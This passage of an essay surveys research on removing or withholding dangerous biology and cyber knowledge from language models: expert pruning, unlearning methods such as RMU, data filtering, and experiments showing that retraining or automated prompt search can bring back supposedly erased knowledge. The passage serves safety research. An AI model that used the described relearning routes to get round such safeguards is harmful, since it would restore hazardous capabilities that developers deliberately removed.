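Each removal mainly hurt performance on the subject it targeted. In a separate test, Dong and colleagues kept only half of the experts, chosen using 25 examples from the relevant subject. The model averaged 66.55 over eight tests, compared with 67.20 for the full model and 17.44 when the half was chosen at random. Random pruning also did badly in the Llama experiment until retraining repaired the damage, so the two results may not conflict.

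The removals in the table are selective but far from complete. Without its science-only experts, the model still scored 59% on a four-option science test where guessing gives 25%. Most of what it needed must have been in experts it also uses for other subjects. *PreMoE* (2025) found that, in the same model, any two subjects shared 80 to 86% of their 128 most useful experts but only 4 to 16% of their top two.

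Neurons inside the experts show a similar pattern. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the most important 6.25% of neurons for each of several subjects in six models. Two samples of text shared 58 to 74% of these neurons when they came from the same subject and 15 to 24% when they came from different subjects. Chance overlap would be about 6%.

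Zhou and colleagues also compared the neurons identified using multiple-choice questions with those identified using written-answer tasks on similar material. The two sets overlapped by only about 35%. This is a concern for any plan to locate virology in a model with a multiple-choice test, because deleting the neurons the test identifies could ruin the model's test score while leaving much of its ability to write out a laboratory procedure.

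These are also fairly distant subjects, such as mathematics, medicine and code. None of these experiments tried to separate two neighbouring parts of biology.

### What AlphaZero and AlphaFold have in common

Some narrow systems reached or passed human level without starting from a general model. AlphaZero began with random moves and the rules of the game, and trained a separate network for each game. In 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, then one of the best chess programs, it won 155 and lost 6. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 known protein structures and large databases of protein sequences. It can't strictly be compared with human level, because nobody can work out a protein's shape by looking at its sequence, but in an international contest in 2020 many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements.

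These systems show that great skill doesn't always require generality. But their tasks share some unusual features. Results can be scored exactly, because a game has a winner and a predicted structure can be checked against the measured one. Examples are plentiful, since AlphaZero made its own by playing and AlphaFold could use those that biologists had spent decades collecting. The problem also comes in a fixed form, such as a board position or a sequence of amino acids, so the system doesn't have to understand language or people.

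AlphaZero's training also gave it easier tasks before harder ones automatically. It always played against a copy of itself, so its opponents got stronger as it did. In the parity experiment, the researchers had to add the easier tasks to the data by hand.

Medicine and law have few of these features. Contest programming falls in between, since a computer can check a solution exactly but the problem is written in prose. A system has to be able to read the problem, and developers usually get that ability from a general language model.

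### Specialists and general models in coding and mathematics

OpenAI ran a fairly direct comparison in programming. In 2024 it took its general reasoning model o1, gave it extra training on programming problems, and added a hand-built procedure for generating thousands of solutions and choosing which to submit. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that this specialist, o1-ioi, scored 213 points at that year's International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. Its successor o3, which had no hand-built contest strategy, later scored 395.64 on the same problems under the same limit of 50 submissions per problem. The gold medal threshold was about 360. On Codeforces, a programming contest website, the specialist had a rating of 2214 and o3 had 2724.

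During training, o3 learned some of the tricks that engineers had built into the specialist, such as writing a slow but simple solution to check a fast one. But o3 was also a newer model with more training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of generality. It does show how soon a specialist can become outdated. A year later, *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) reported a gold-level result on the 2025 problems with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download. The method was to generate many solutions and select among them.

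Developers have since returned, in a way, to specialized systems. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, ran an NVIDIA system on the olympiad's 2026 problems during the contest. It scored 535.4 out of 600, and the best human contestant scored 498.27. The run was unofficial, nobody from the olympiad supervised it, and it used up to 760 processors.

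That system was specialized only in its last stage of training. It began as a general model with 550 billion weights, which NVIDIA fine-tuned on solutions written by GLM-5.2, another general model. On single attempts at the 2025 problems, GLM-5.2 scored 66.0% and the fine-tuned system scored 59.4%. NVIDIA did not report how GLM-5.2 would do with the same procedure for generating and refining solutions. A much smaller NVIDIA model rose from 130 points to 280 after training on another general model's solutions. When Ficek and colleagues skipped that stage and used reinforcement learning alone, the smaller model gained only about 19 points.

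In mathematics, the best-known specialist is AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. According to *LAMP* (2026), it combined reinforcement learning with automatic proof checking and autoformalisation, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematics into a language a computer can check. Several later provers are language models with further training on formal proofs. Others combine a specialised prover with a general model. *LEAP* (2026) describes one of these, Hilbert, which uses Google's Gemini as the general model.

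Calling such systems narrow can be misleading. Fine-tuning a general model on contest problems makes it better at contests and may make it worse at other things, but nobody has tried to remove its knowledge of chemistry. Ficek and his co-authors tested only programming ability. A customer who buys a coding model may well get all the general model's other abilities too.

### Whether training in one field improves others

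If skills share a core, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, practice in one field should help in the rest. Cheng, Hao and colleagues tested this in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), using two sizes of Qwen2.5, a general model from Alibaba. They trained the model with reinforcement learning on 3,000 problems from one of six fields at a time, then tested it on all six.

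The model improved at mathematics, coding and science whichever of the six fields it practised. It hardly improved at logic puzzles, predicting a program's output, or answering questions about tables unless it practised that field. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5 had seen a great deal of mathematics, code and science in pretraining, so almost any practice could bring out what it already knew, while it had to learn the other three. Practice in other fields also helped much more with easy mathematics problems than with hard ones. Practising a mixture of all six fields worked about as well for each field as practising it alone, and sometimes better.

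*When Domains Interact* (2026) found much the same in a newer and smaller Qwen model. Training in any of four fields raised the model's mathematics score, but improving at logic or puzzles mostly required training on that field's own data.

Some of the apparent transfer may come from learning to give answers in the right format. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to find counterexamples to false theorems, and its score on one general mathematics test rose from 13% to 65%. On another test, where the original model already formatted its answers correctly, the score rose only from 83% to 88%, which is probably closer to the real improvement in reasoning.

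The training method also affects whether gains carry over to other tasks. That model's whole gain on the second test came from reinforcement learning, and none came from copying worked examples. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found a similar pattern in more than 20 models with strong mathematics scores. Those trained with reinforcement learning often improved outside mathematics too, while those trained to copy worked solutions often got worse at other things.

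Even with reinforcement learning, training a model on one skill can make it worse at another. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on mathematics raised a model's average score on puzzles from 9 to 24% but made it worse at coding. Cheng and his co-authors found that replacing ordinary mathematics problems with harder ones raised scores on a difficult mathematics test from 15.8 to 21.7% but lowered scores on an easy coding test from 82.3 to 73.1%. These results don't fit the idea that every kind of training strengthens a single core ability, or the idea that skills are completely separate.

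All of these models had already been through broad pretraining, so the studies can't show whether a model could learn mathematics well with no biology in its data. They do give some evidence of how later training in one field affects performance in others. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) found that training on coding raised scores by 9 points on coding and 15 on mathematics, but that neither coding nor mathematics training helped with tasks that depend on specialist knowledge. A developer could therefore probably make a model much better at mathematics without teaching it any new virology, though the model might make better use of the virology it had already learned.

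## Experiments on removing knowledge from trained models

Unlearning is much cheaper than training a new model without the unwanted material. It is also a harder test of the domain claim than pruning experts, because the knowledge to remove and the knowledge to keep may both be biology.

### How RMU works

As a language model processes text, each layer passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next layer. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to produce the wrong activations on dangerous text and the usual ones on all other text. They first called their method CUT. The published version of the paper has a revised method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), and researchers still compare newer methods with it.

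For the dangerous text, Li and colleagues collected biology papers related to the WMDP questions and documents about hacking from GitHub. The text to preserve came from Wikipedia. Training then lowered a loss with two terms:

*L* = *L*(forget) + α · *L*(retain)

*L*(forget) = average of ‖*h*ₙₑw(*x*) − (*h*ₒₗd(*x*) + *c*·*v*)‖² over the dangerous texts

*L*(retain) = average of ‖*h*ₙₑw(*x*) − *h*ₒₗd(*x*)‖² over the Wikipedia texts

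Here *x* is a piece of text, and *h*ₒₗd(*x*) and *h*ₙₑw(*x*) are the activations at one chosen layer of the original model and the model in training, respectively. Training pushes the activations in the direction *v*, the number *c* sets how far, and α sets how much the second term counts. The symbol ‖·‖² stands for squared distance, the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers in two lists.

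Suppose a layer had only two activations, the original model produced (1, 2) on a dangerous text, and *c*·*v* was (5, 0). The target would be (6, 2). The new model starts as a copy of the original, so its forget loss would start at 5² + 0² = 25 and would fall to 4 if training moved the activations to (4, 2). The same shift on a Wikipedia text would add 9α to the total loss. Training therefore favours weight changes that shift the activations on dangerous texts but not on Wikipedia texts.

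In CUT, *v* is the difference between the model's activations after a prompt that calls it a novice at, for example, bioterrorism and after one that calls it an expert. Training changed the weights of only three layers. RMU's target is a random vector, so the later layers receive something close to noise.

The table shows CUT's results on two models and the results of three earlier methods on the smaller model. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects. Guessing gives 25% in every column.

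| Model | Dangerous biology | Dangerous cyber knowledge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Zephyr-7B, SCRUB | 45.2% | 38.4% | 53.7% |
| Zephyr-7B, SSD | 55.2% | 34.0% | 41.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 59.5% | 38.2% | 45.2% |
| Yi-34B, original | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi-34B, CUT | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

CUT did well on the first part of the test for clean removal. Scores on dangerous knowledge fell nearly to the level of guessing, though without a reference model nobody knows whether that is the right level. Li and colleagues also tested the models on 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive to publish, and the scores were similar to the WMDP scores both before and after unlearning. Simple classifiers trained to read the answers from the edited models' activations did only slightly better than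 chance.

They also ran an automated search for prompts that would make Yi-34B answer two dangerous questions. The search succeeded on the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but the edited model was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps. They reasonably took this as a sign of resilience. But a model that had never learned virology would probably have given a fluent wrong answer, so the gibberish suggests that the edit disrupted the model whenever the subject came up.

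CUT did less well on the second part of the test, preserving performance elsewhere, than the MMLU column suggests. Its scores in college biology and college computer science held up, but those in introductory virology and computer security dropped a lot. These two losses barely change the MMLU figure because it is an average over 57 subjects.

Some of that damage may come from using Wikipedia as the text to preserve. Li and colleagues had prepared collections of harmless biology and computing texts for this purpose, but CUT worked better without them because training on related material tended to bring the removed knowledge back. Wikipedia, however, provided very little information for separating dangerous virology from ordinary virology. The researchers did not try to remove dangerous chemistry knowledge because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general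 abilities.

They also acknowledged that CUT does not stop someone who has the weights from retraining the model, so it fails the third part of the test.

### Whether the knowledge is gone or hidden

A relearning test can be hard to interpret, because a model that does well on virology after training on virology questions may have already had the knowledge or may have learned it from the questions. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by using facts chosen so that knowing some of them doesn't help in guessing the others. For example, knowing that the World Health Organization dates from 1948 doesn't help in guessing the year of an unrelated earthquake.

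They applied unlearning to a whole set of such facts, retrained the model on four fifths of them (628 facts), and tested it on the other 157. Since the retraining couldn't teach the model those 157, any that came back must still have been in the weights. Their measure was

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

The researchers tested RMU and two other methods, mostly on Llama 3 8B, using dates of historical events, general-knowledge questions, and WMDP questions with overlapping ones removed. When unlearning did little harm to other knowledge, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method.

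The 88% recovery rate slightly overstates the attacker's success, because it counts correct guesses as recovered knowledge. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, a model that had lost all the knowledge would still score about 25% by guessing, for a recovery rate of 25/60, or 42%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 52.8%, so about 79% of the above-chance score would have returned, and most of the knowledge would never have been removed.

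Deeb and Roger then increased the strength of the unlearning until it ruined the model's other knowledge. With RMU, accuracy on the material the model was supposed to keep fell to 25%, and retraining still brought back most of the historical dates. Even when they dropped the retain term from the loss, the facts often came back. So the need to protect useful knowledge doesn't explain why these methods failed to erase the facts.

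The exception was a set of invented birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning shortly before removing them. For two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly shallow changes, which are easy to reverse. When an experiment teaches a model something in order to remove it, the removal may therefore look more thorough than it would for knowledge from pretraining.

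Deeb and Roger's method can show that unlearning hid facts, but it can't show that unlearning removed them. If retraining a model on some of the facts brings back the others, they were only hidden, but if the others don't return, the unlearning may have hidden each fact separately. The method also works only for facts, as Deeb and Roger point out. Nobody can divide the ability to write code into independent pieces and be sure that retraining a model on some of them doesn't help it relearn the rest.

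Other researchers have also recovered knowledge that unlearning had supposedly removed.

### Looking for the place where knowledge sits

One explanation is that unlearning methods change the wrong weights. This is hard to check in an ordinary model because nobody knows which weights store the knowledge. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) chose those weights in advance. They took 1,200 fictional people from an existing dataset, which gave details such as their email addresses, birthplaces, phone numbers and driving licences. They divided these people into six groups, three to be forgotten and three to be kept, and continued the training of two models, with about 1 billion and 7 billion weights. They assigned each group a different, randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights, and only those weights could change when the training text was about someone in that group.

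They then applied existing unlearning methods and checked whether the weights that held the unwanted facts had changed more than the others. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from those that held the facts changed more than a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere, so 0.5 is chance. In the smaller model, with email addresses, SimNPO scored highest at 0.515, although it had suppressed the addresses very well in the model's answers.

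For comparison, Boglioni and colleagues gave a simple method the correct location and allowed it to change only those weights. It scored 0.915, as one would expect, but it also forgot the addresses it was supposed to forget, kept most of the others, and lost little general ability. After retraining on other people's details, it leaked the fewest forgotten email addresses of any method. (With phone numbers and licence numbers, SimNPO was just as resistant.)

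The result shows that a crude edit can erase facts fairly well when it changes the right weights. But the facts to forget and the facts to keep were in separate weights by design, and knowledge of virology and immunology may not be separated this way in an ordinary model. Boglioni and colleagues accept that knowledge may not have a definite location in many models. They also made the task easier by always pairing different types of detail, such as email addresses to forget and phone numbers to keep, because some methods did badly even on invented data when both sets contained the same type.

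### Copying an unlearned model into new weights

Another approach is to discard the old weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) began by training a model to imitate the outputs of an oracle, a second model that had never seen the unwanted material. This should have been the ideal form of unlearning, but a few steps of fine-tuning could undo it, because the model had learned to answer as if it were ignorant while the knowledge remained in its weights.

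Researchers found that distillation helps remove knowledge. A new network trained only to match the outputs of an unlearned model has no direct access to knowledge that the unlearned model retains but does not show in its outputs. The new network learns the useful abilities because they appear in those outputs, and learns much less of the rest.

Training a new network from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues also tried a compromise called UNDO. They copied the unlearned model, partly corrupted the copy's weights with random noise, and trained it to imitate the uncorrupted version. More noise makes the removed ability harder to bring back but requires more training to repair the useful ones, so a developer can choose how much compute to use for more protection. UNDO gave better trade-offs between compute and robustness than earlier methods on artificial language and arithmetic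 tasks, and it also made unlearning more robust on WMDP.

This is good evidence that ordinary unlearning fails because the weights still contain what they learned in earlier training. The imitator gave much the same answers as the oracle, yet its unlearning was easy to reverse. The useful abilities also don't seem to have required the unwanted one, since a network that learned them from an unlearned teacher should otherwise have acquired it too. But artificial languages and arithmetic are much tidier than biology, and the approach loses some of the savings that made unlearning attractive.

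### Knowledge with two uses

Even if knowledge could be erased reliably, developers would still have to decide what to erase. Barez, Fu, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, argue that dual-use knowledge, which has both harmful and beneficial uses, is a basic limit on unlearning as a safety measure. Their main examples are cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The same limit applies to Mateusz's programming agent, which would have to fix vulnerabilities without being able to plant them.

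People confuse two problems with removing knowledge from a model. Sometimes the model stores a harmful fact and a useful fact in the same weights, and a better method might remove only the harmful one. At other times the harmful use and the useful use depend on the same fact, so no method can separate them. The only choice is whether the model should have that fact.

Other knowledge becomes dangerous only in combination. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) gives the example of high-school chemistry. A model might be able to work out something harmful from it, but removing all of it would probably be going too far. A developer can delete a particular poison recipe much more easily than the ability to work one out.

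Barez and colleagues also warn that unlearning may conflict with a model's other safety mechanisms. A model that no longer understands what makes a virus dangerous, for instance, may be worse at recognising requests it should refuse.

Li and colleagues warned that removing cybersecurity knowledge from a model could harm defenders as much as attackers. They proposed giving the public the edited model and letting approved researchers use the original. This again relies on restricting access, and it fails if someone steals the original.

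### Measuring the separation

Earlier benchmarks measured forgetting on one set of questions and usefulness on another, often about unrelated subjects. Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, instead assembled 2,583 pairs of examples on 68 dual-use concepts, including encryption, social engineering and chemical synthesis. In each pair, one example uses the concept for harm and the other harmlessly. The harmful answers came from an existing dataset of responses by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and the newer GPT-5 wrote the harmless ones. Kale and Harris fine-tuned models on both halves, applied unlearning to the harmful half, and had another language model score the models' answers from 0 to 1. Their measure, called separation, is the helpfulness score of the harmless answers minus the harmfulness score of the harmful ones.

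These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Both halves, then gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Both halves, then RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Harmless half, plus refusals of harmful requests | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Harmless half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Gradient ascent, the crudest form of unlearning, trains a model to get worse at predicting the harmful text. In this experiment, it made the model nearly harmless but also nearly useless. RMU did best of the four unlearning methods tested on this model, but it achieved only half the separation of a model never trained on the harmful half of the text.

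The last row falls short of proving that the two uses are separable. The Llama model had a harmfulness of only 0.08 before any of this training, although its earlier training data presumably included plenty about fraud and hacking. So the low score in the last row may reflect a tendency to refuse that the model already had. *ConceptGuard* leaves out the most dangerous subjects, such as bioterrorism. And a model might tell the two halves apart partly by style, since different models wrote them.

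On the smallest Qwen model, "automation" was among the three concepts that separated best under three of the four methods, but on Llama it was among the worst three under all four. This suggests that a concept's content isn't the only thing that makes it hard to separate, though robotics and surveillance often did badly on both models. RMU's separation also rose with the size of the Qwen model, from 0.26 at 3 billion weights to 0.53 at 32 billion. The unmodified models improved with size too, though less, so this is only weak evidence that greater capability makes selective control easier.

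### Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning

Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, used the *ConceptGuard* pairs to try to protect the harmless uses. The method records a model's activations on the harmless questions and finds the few directions that account for most of them, usually 95% by squared size. Training can then change the weights only in ways that have no effect along those directions.

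Write *V* for a matrix whose columns are the protected directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, and *I* for the matrix that leaves every list of numbers unchanged. The matrix

*P* = *I* − *VV*ᵀ

removes the protected part of any activation. If Δ*W* is the change that training would make to a layer's weights, the method applies Δ*W*·*P* instead. Suppose that there are only two activations and that harmless questions use only the first. Then *P* turns a harmless activation of (3, 0) into (0, 0), so the edit has no effect on it. It turns a harmful activation of (3, 2) into (0, 2), which the edit can still act on.

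In the layers that Ronchetti changed, the protected directions, which the harmless questions use, took up only 8% of the dimensions on average. That left room for an edit, but the share grows as the method uses more questions. At another point in the network, it rose from 4% with 10 questions to 26.6% with 500.

Training then made the models worse at predicting text about hacking. Compliance with the harmful requests fell from 22.5% to 3.9% on Qwen3.5-4B, but only from 30.6% to 23.3% on Gemma-3-4B. Both models still answered all the harmless questions, though this is little evidence that the answers were good.

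After the edit, the Qwen model's score on the WMDP questions about cyberattacks fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. Ronchetti concludes that the edit mainly steers a model toward refusing and does not erase the facts. SmolLM3-3B, which hardly ever refused anything before the edit, still complied with more than 99% of the harmful requests afterwards. The edited Qwen model's compliance rose from 1.5% to 15.8% when a harmless question and answer on the same concept came before the harmful request.

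The Qwen model's WMDP score didn't recover during 100 steps of retraining, but in that test the edit had lowered it by only 1.2 points, close to the standard error of one score on 1,987 questions (about 1.1 points).

On Granite-4.2-3B the dangerous score did fall, from 38.4% to 28.1%, but so did MMLU, from 52.4% to 32.3%. When Ronchetti protected 99% instead of 95%, MMLU recovered to 43.3% and the dangerous score rose to 33.3%. Every edit that substantially reduced the dangerous knowledge also reduced general knowledge. All four models were small, and Ronchetti did not compare the method with RMU.

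*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) describes another method based on protected directions and compares it with RMU. On two models, the method lowered scores on dangerous biology and cyber knowledge further than RMU did, while keeping MMLU slightly higher. These scores don't show whether the knowledge would stay removed after retraining, since RMU's scores also looked good before anyone retrained the model.

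### Inseparable knowledge or a poor tool

The relearning failures are mostly due to the removal method, fine-tuning. If useful knowledge had been preventing the removal of dangerous knowledge, the methods should have succeeded once Deeb and Roger stopped protecting the useful knowledge, but they still failed. Lee and colleagues' results also suggest that a network can have the useful abilities without a hidden copy of the unwanted one if it doesn't inherit the old weights. Both results are hard to explain if the abilities are inseparable, but they make sense if fine-tuning leaves most of a trained network unchanged.

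The damage to neighbouring subjects is better evidence for the domain claim, but it isn't very strong either. CUT damaged introductory virology, but it used only Wikipedia to determine what to keep. Granite lost 20 points on a test that covers all kinds of subjects, so the edit seems to have harmed the model generally, and the loss is little evidence of any special tie between attacking computers and defending them.

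The domain claim is most plausible for skills such as finding security holes, where the attacker and the defender do much the same work. The relearning experiments on real dangerous material mainly tested facts, so they can't refute the claim for such skills. Many dangerous facts, such as the exact steps of a laboratory procedure, are not obviously needed to understand the rest of biology.

Unlearning may still be worth doing when a company keeps the weights private and customers can only send questions, since hidden knowledge is at least harder to reach. It gives little protection once someone has the weights. Filtering the dangerous material out before training is a better way to test whether the knowledge can be separated from the model's other abilities, because knowledge the model never learned can't remain hidden in its weights.

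## Experiments on keeping knowledge out during training

The goal of data filtering is to build the reference model itself, which never learned the unwanted material. With a perfect filter, the model would automatically pass two parts of the test for clean removal. It would know nothing of the forget domain beyond what it could work out for itself, and it would need as much training to learn the subject as a model learning it for the first time. Researchers would only have to test its other abilities. Real filters miss some of the material and delete some harmless text, so researchers also have to measure the effect of those mistakes.

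### Filtering by token and by document

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to train language models that were capable in biology but not in medicine. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because their models were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring. They counted symptoms, treatments, drugs, human physiology, virology and immunology as medicine, and kept public health and non-medical genetics and biochemistry in the training data. This boundary is demanding because it separates closely related subjects within the life sciences.

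Developers usually filter whole documents, which works badly when a document mixes subjects. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from English documents that quoted a few French phrases. In the educational web pages that Rathi and Radford used, about 77% of documents contained at least one medical token. Their document classifier flagged 18% of the documents as medical, but about half the tokens in those documents were about something else. A document filter therefore misses scattered medical sentences and throws away a lot of harmless text.

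The researchers also filtered individual tokens, in two ways. Take the sentence "The farmer sold his wheat and took penicillin for an infected hand." Under loss masking, the model still reads "penicillin" when it predicts the later words, but the training program ignores how well the model predicted "penicillin" itself, so the model never learns to produce that word. Under removal, a blank marker replaces the word, so the model doesn't see it either.

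Rathi and Radford labelled the training data automatically, because billions of tokens were too many to label by hand. They used Gemma 2, a Google model whose internal activations other researchers had already broken down into thousands of features, many tied to a recognisable topic. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens so that it would cover all of "insert the catheter" and not only the last word. Running Gemma over the whole training set would have taken too much compute, so they trained a much smaller classifier to reproduce these labels. The classifier uses the words on both sides of a token, since "virus" could belong to medicine or to computing. Its labels still differed from the originals about 11% of the time.

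### How far the filters set the models back

Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and expressed the effect of each filter as a compute slowdown:

compute slowdown = computing spent on the filtered model / computing an unfiltered model needs for the same loss on medical text

Suppose (with invented numbers) that an unfiltered model reaches a loss of 2.7 on medical text after 10 units of computing, while a filtered model needs 1,000 units to reach the same loss. The filtered model has used 100 times as much computing, so the slowdown is 100.

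At the largest model size, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and over 7,000-fold for token removal. The second figure is probably rough. Rathi and Radford scaled up their models and training data together, so computing grew with about the square of the number of weights, and their largest model used roughly 900 times as much as their smallest. An unfiltered model with 7,000 times less computing than the largest would be smaller than any they trained, so estimating its loss means extending the trend beyond their data. Even after a sizeable correction, though, token removal would still cause a much larger slowdown than document filtering.

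Both filters also had a larger effect on larger models. Extra computing improved the filtered models' predictions of medical text, but it improved the unfiltered models' faster. The gap therefore widened with size over this range, whereas it should have narrowed if bigger models could easily rebuild medicine from the biology they had learned.

After some training in answering multiple-choice questions, the largest filtered models scored near chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. In free conversation, the model trained with loss masking attributed botulism, a form of food poisoning, to bullying, peer pressure and social media. Biology scores fell slightly under token filtering, but Rathi and Radford saw no noticeable loss in the humanities or in sciences outside biology and medicine.

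These results also bear on Barez and colleagues' worry about unlearning, that a model which doesn't understand a danger may fail to recognise requests it should refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and refused hardly any ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suspect that recognising unfamiliar words is enough for this kind of refusal. Models trained with token filtering were noticeably worse than the unfiltered model at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily teach such a model to discuss one and refuse the other.

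Finally, they retrained the models on medical papers until each matched the unfiltered model's medical loss. At the largest size, the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens to reach that loss as the model treated with RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous text. Loss masking required 3 times as many tokens as RMU, and document filtering 1.5 times as many. The 7,000-fold slowdown compares two models trained from scratch. An attacker starts with a model that already has its grammar, chemistry and biology, so the slowdown doesn't mean that an attacker needs 7,000 times as much training.

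### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied larger models and a subject closer to the real danger. They are mostly from EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models, and the UK AI Security Institute. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on the biology behind the WMDP questions.

EleutherAI's filter had two stages. First, a simple program searched every training document for suspicious terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 biology documents. Documents with two or more of these terms then went to a classifier, which decided whether to delete them. The group's blog summary, *Deep Ignorance*, gives the scale as over 400 million documents and about 6,000 terms. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and deleted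 every document the first stage caught, 8.42% of the pretraining documents.

A model can score 46% on the usual WMDP biology test by always choosing the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them. On that version, the filtered models scored at chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with Circuit Breaking, an unlearning method that works on activations much as RMU does. The filtered models showed no loss on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology.

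The filtered models' main advantage was their resistance to retraining. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, and the models remained substantially resistant throughout. Ordinary fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles, which was not intended to recover the knowledge, undid Circuit Breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' scores.

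O'Brien and colleagues point out that this is not much retraining in absolute terms. It used about 1/1,800 as much text as pretraining and took some 17 hours on two processors. Anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run many thousands. The researchers think good data may be harder for an attacker to get than computing power. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, even though they contain only fairly harmless material. But nobody has measured how much dangerous text an attacker would need.

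O'Brien and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the biology documents with false information, and added the rewritten versions to the training data. They hoped this would make it harder to teach the models the real facts later than filtering alone would. But it slowed relearning only slightly at best, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions. They suspect that the false documents still taught the models enough about biology to guess well.

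Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for shaping behaviour. Other researchers who filtered out toxic or generally harmful text found that their models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise knowledge comes from a small share of documents, so removing those documents removes the knowledge, whereas a model needs no particular facts to be rude or willing to help a criminal. If they are right, filtering is useful for capability control but a poor substitute for motivation selection.

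### What AI companies have reported

Anthropic tested filtering on models of its own. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models from scratch, one on data from which a classifier had removed material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and one on unfiltered data. The filter lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the share of above-chance performance that remained was

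(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67

which is the basis for Anthropic's description of a 33% reduction. Scores on general knowledge, prose, code, and ordinary chemistry and biology did not fall significantly.

The experiment is weaker evidence than that percentage makes it seem. The unfiltered model scored less than 9 points above chance, so there was little knowledge to remove, and the filtered model kept two thirds of that advantage. Chen and colleagues did not test whether retraining would restore the lost third.

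Chen and colleagues also found that a filter can sort sample documents well and still fail in practice. They added a second check by a large language model that had scored best of all their methods on the sample documents. With this check, the filter no longer reduced dangerous knowledge and even raised it slightly. They think real web pages may have been too different from the sample documents, which a language model had written for the purpose.

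OpenAI has reported less about its filtering. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes the document OpenAI published with its open-weight gpt-oss models. OpenAI wrote that it had filtered harmful content out of the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the original idea for Deep Ignorance, told Fortune that companies could easily do such work but are too secretive for outsiders to know whether they do. O'Brien and colleagues found that several other developers had also mentioned filtering, but none had given precise details of what and how much they removed or how they checked the result. OpenAI published no unfiltered version of the gpt-oss models for comparison, so they can't serve as evidence for or against the domain claim.

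### The price of an imprecise filter

A filter's precision is the share of the documents it deleted that should have been deleted, and its recall is the share of the documents that should have been deleted that it caught. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the filter from *Deep Ignorance* had a precision of only 44% at a recall of 98%, and removed over 8% of the training data.

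If those rates held for the whole training set, the filter would delete 84,200 of every million documents. About 37,000 of these would contain the relevant biology and about 47,000 would be harmless. The filter would miss around 760 relevant documents. Losing the harmless documents had no visible effect on the results of O'Brien and colleagues' general tests, but those tests would probably miss damage to a small specialism whose literature shares vocabulary with virology.

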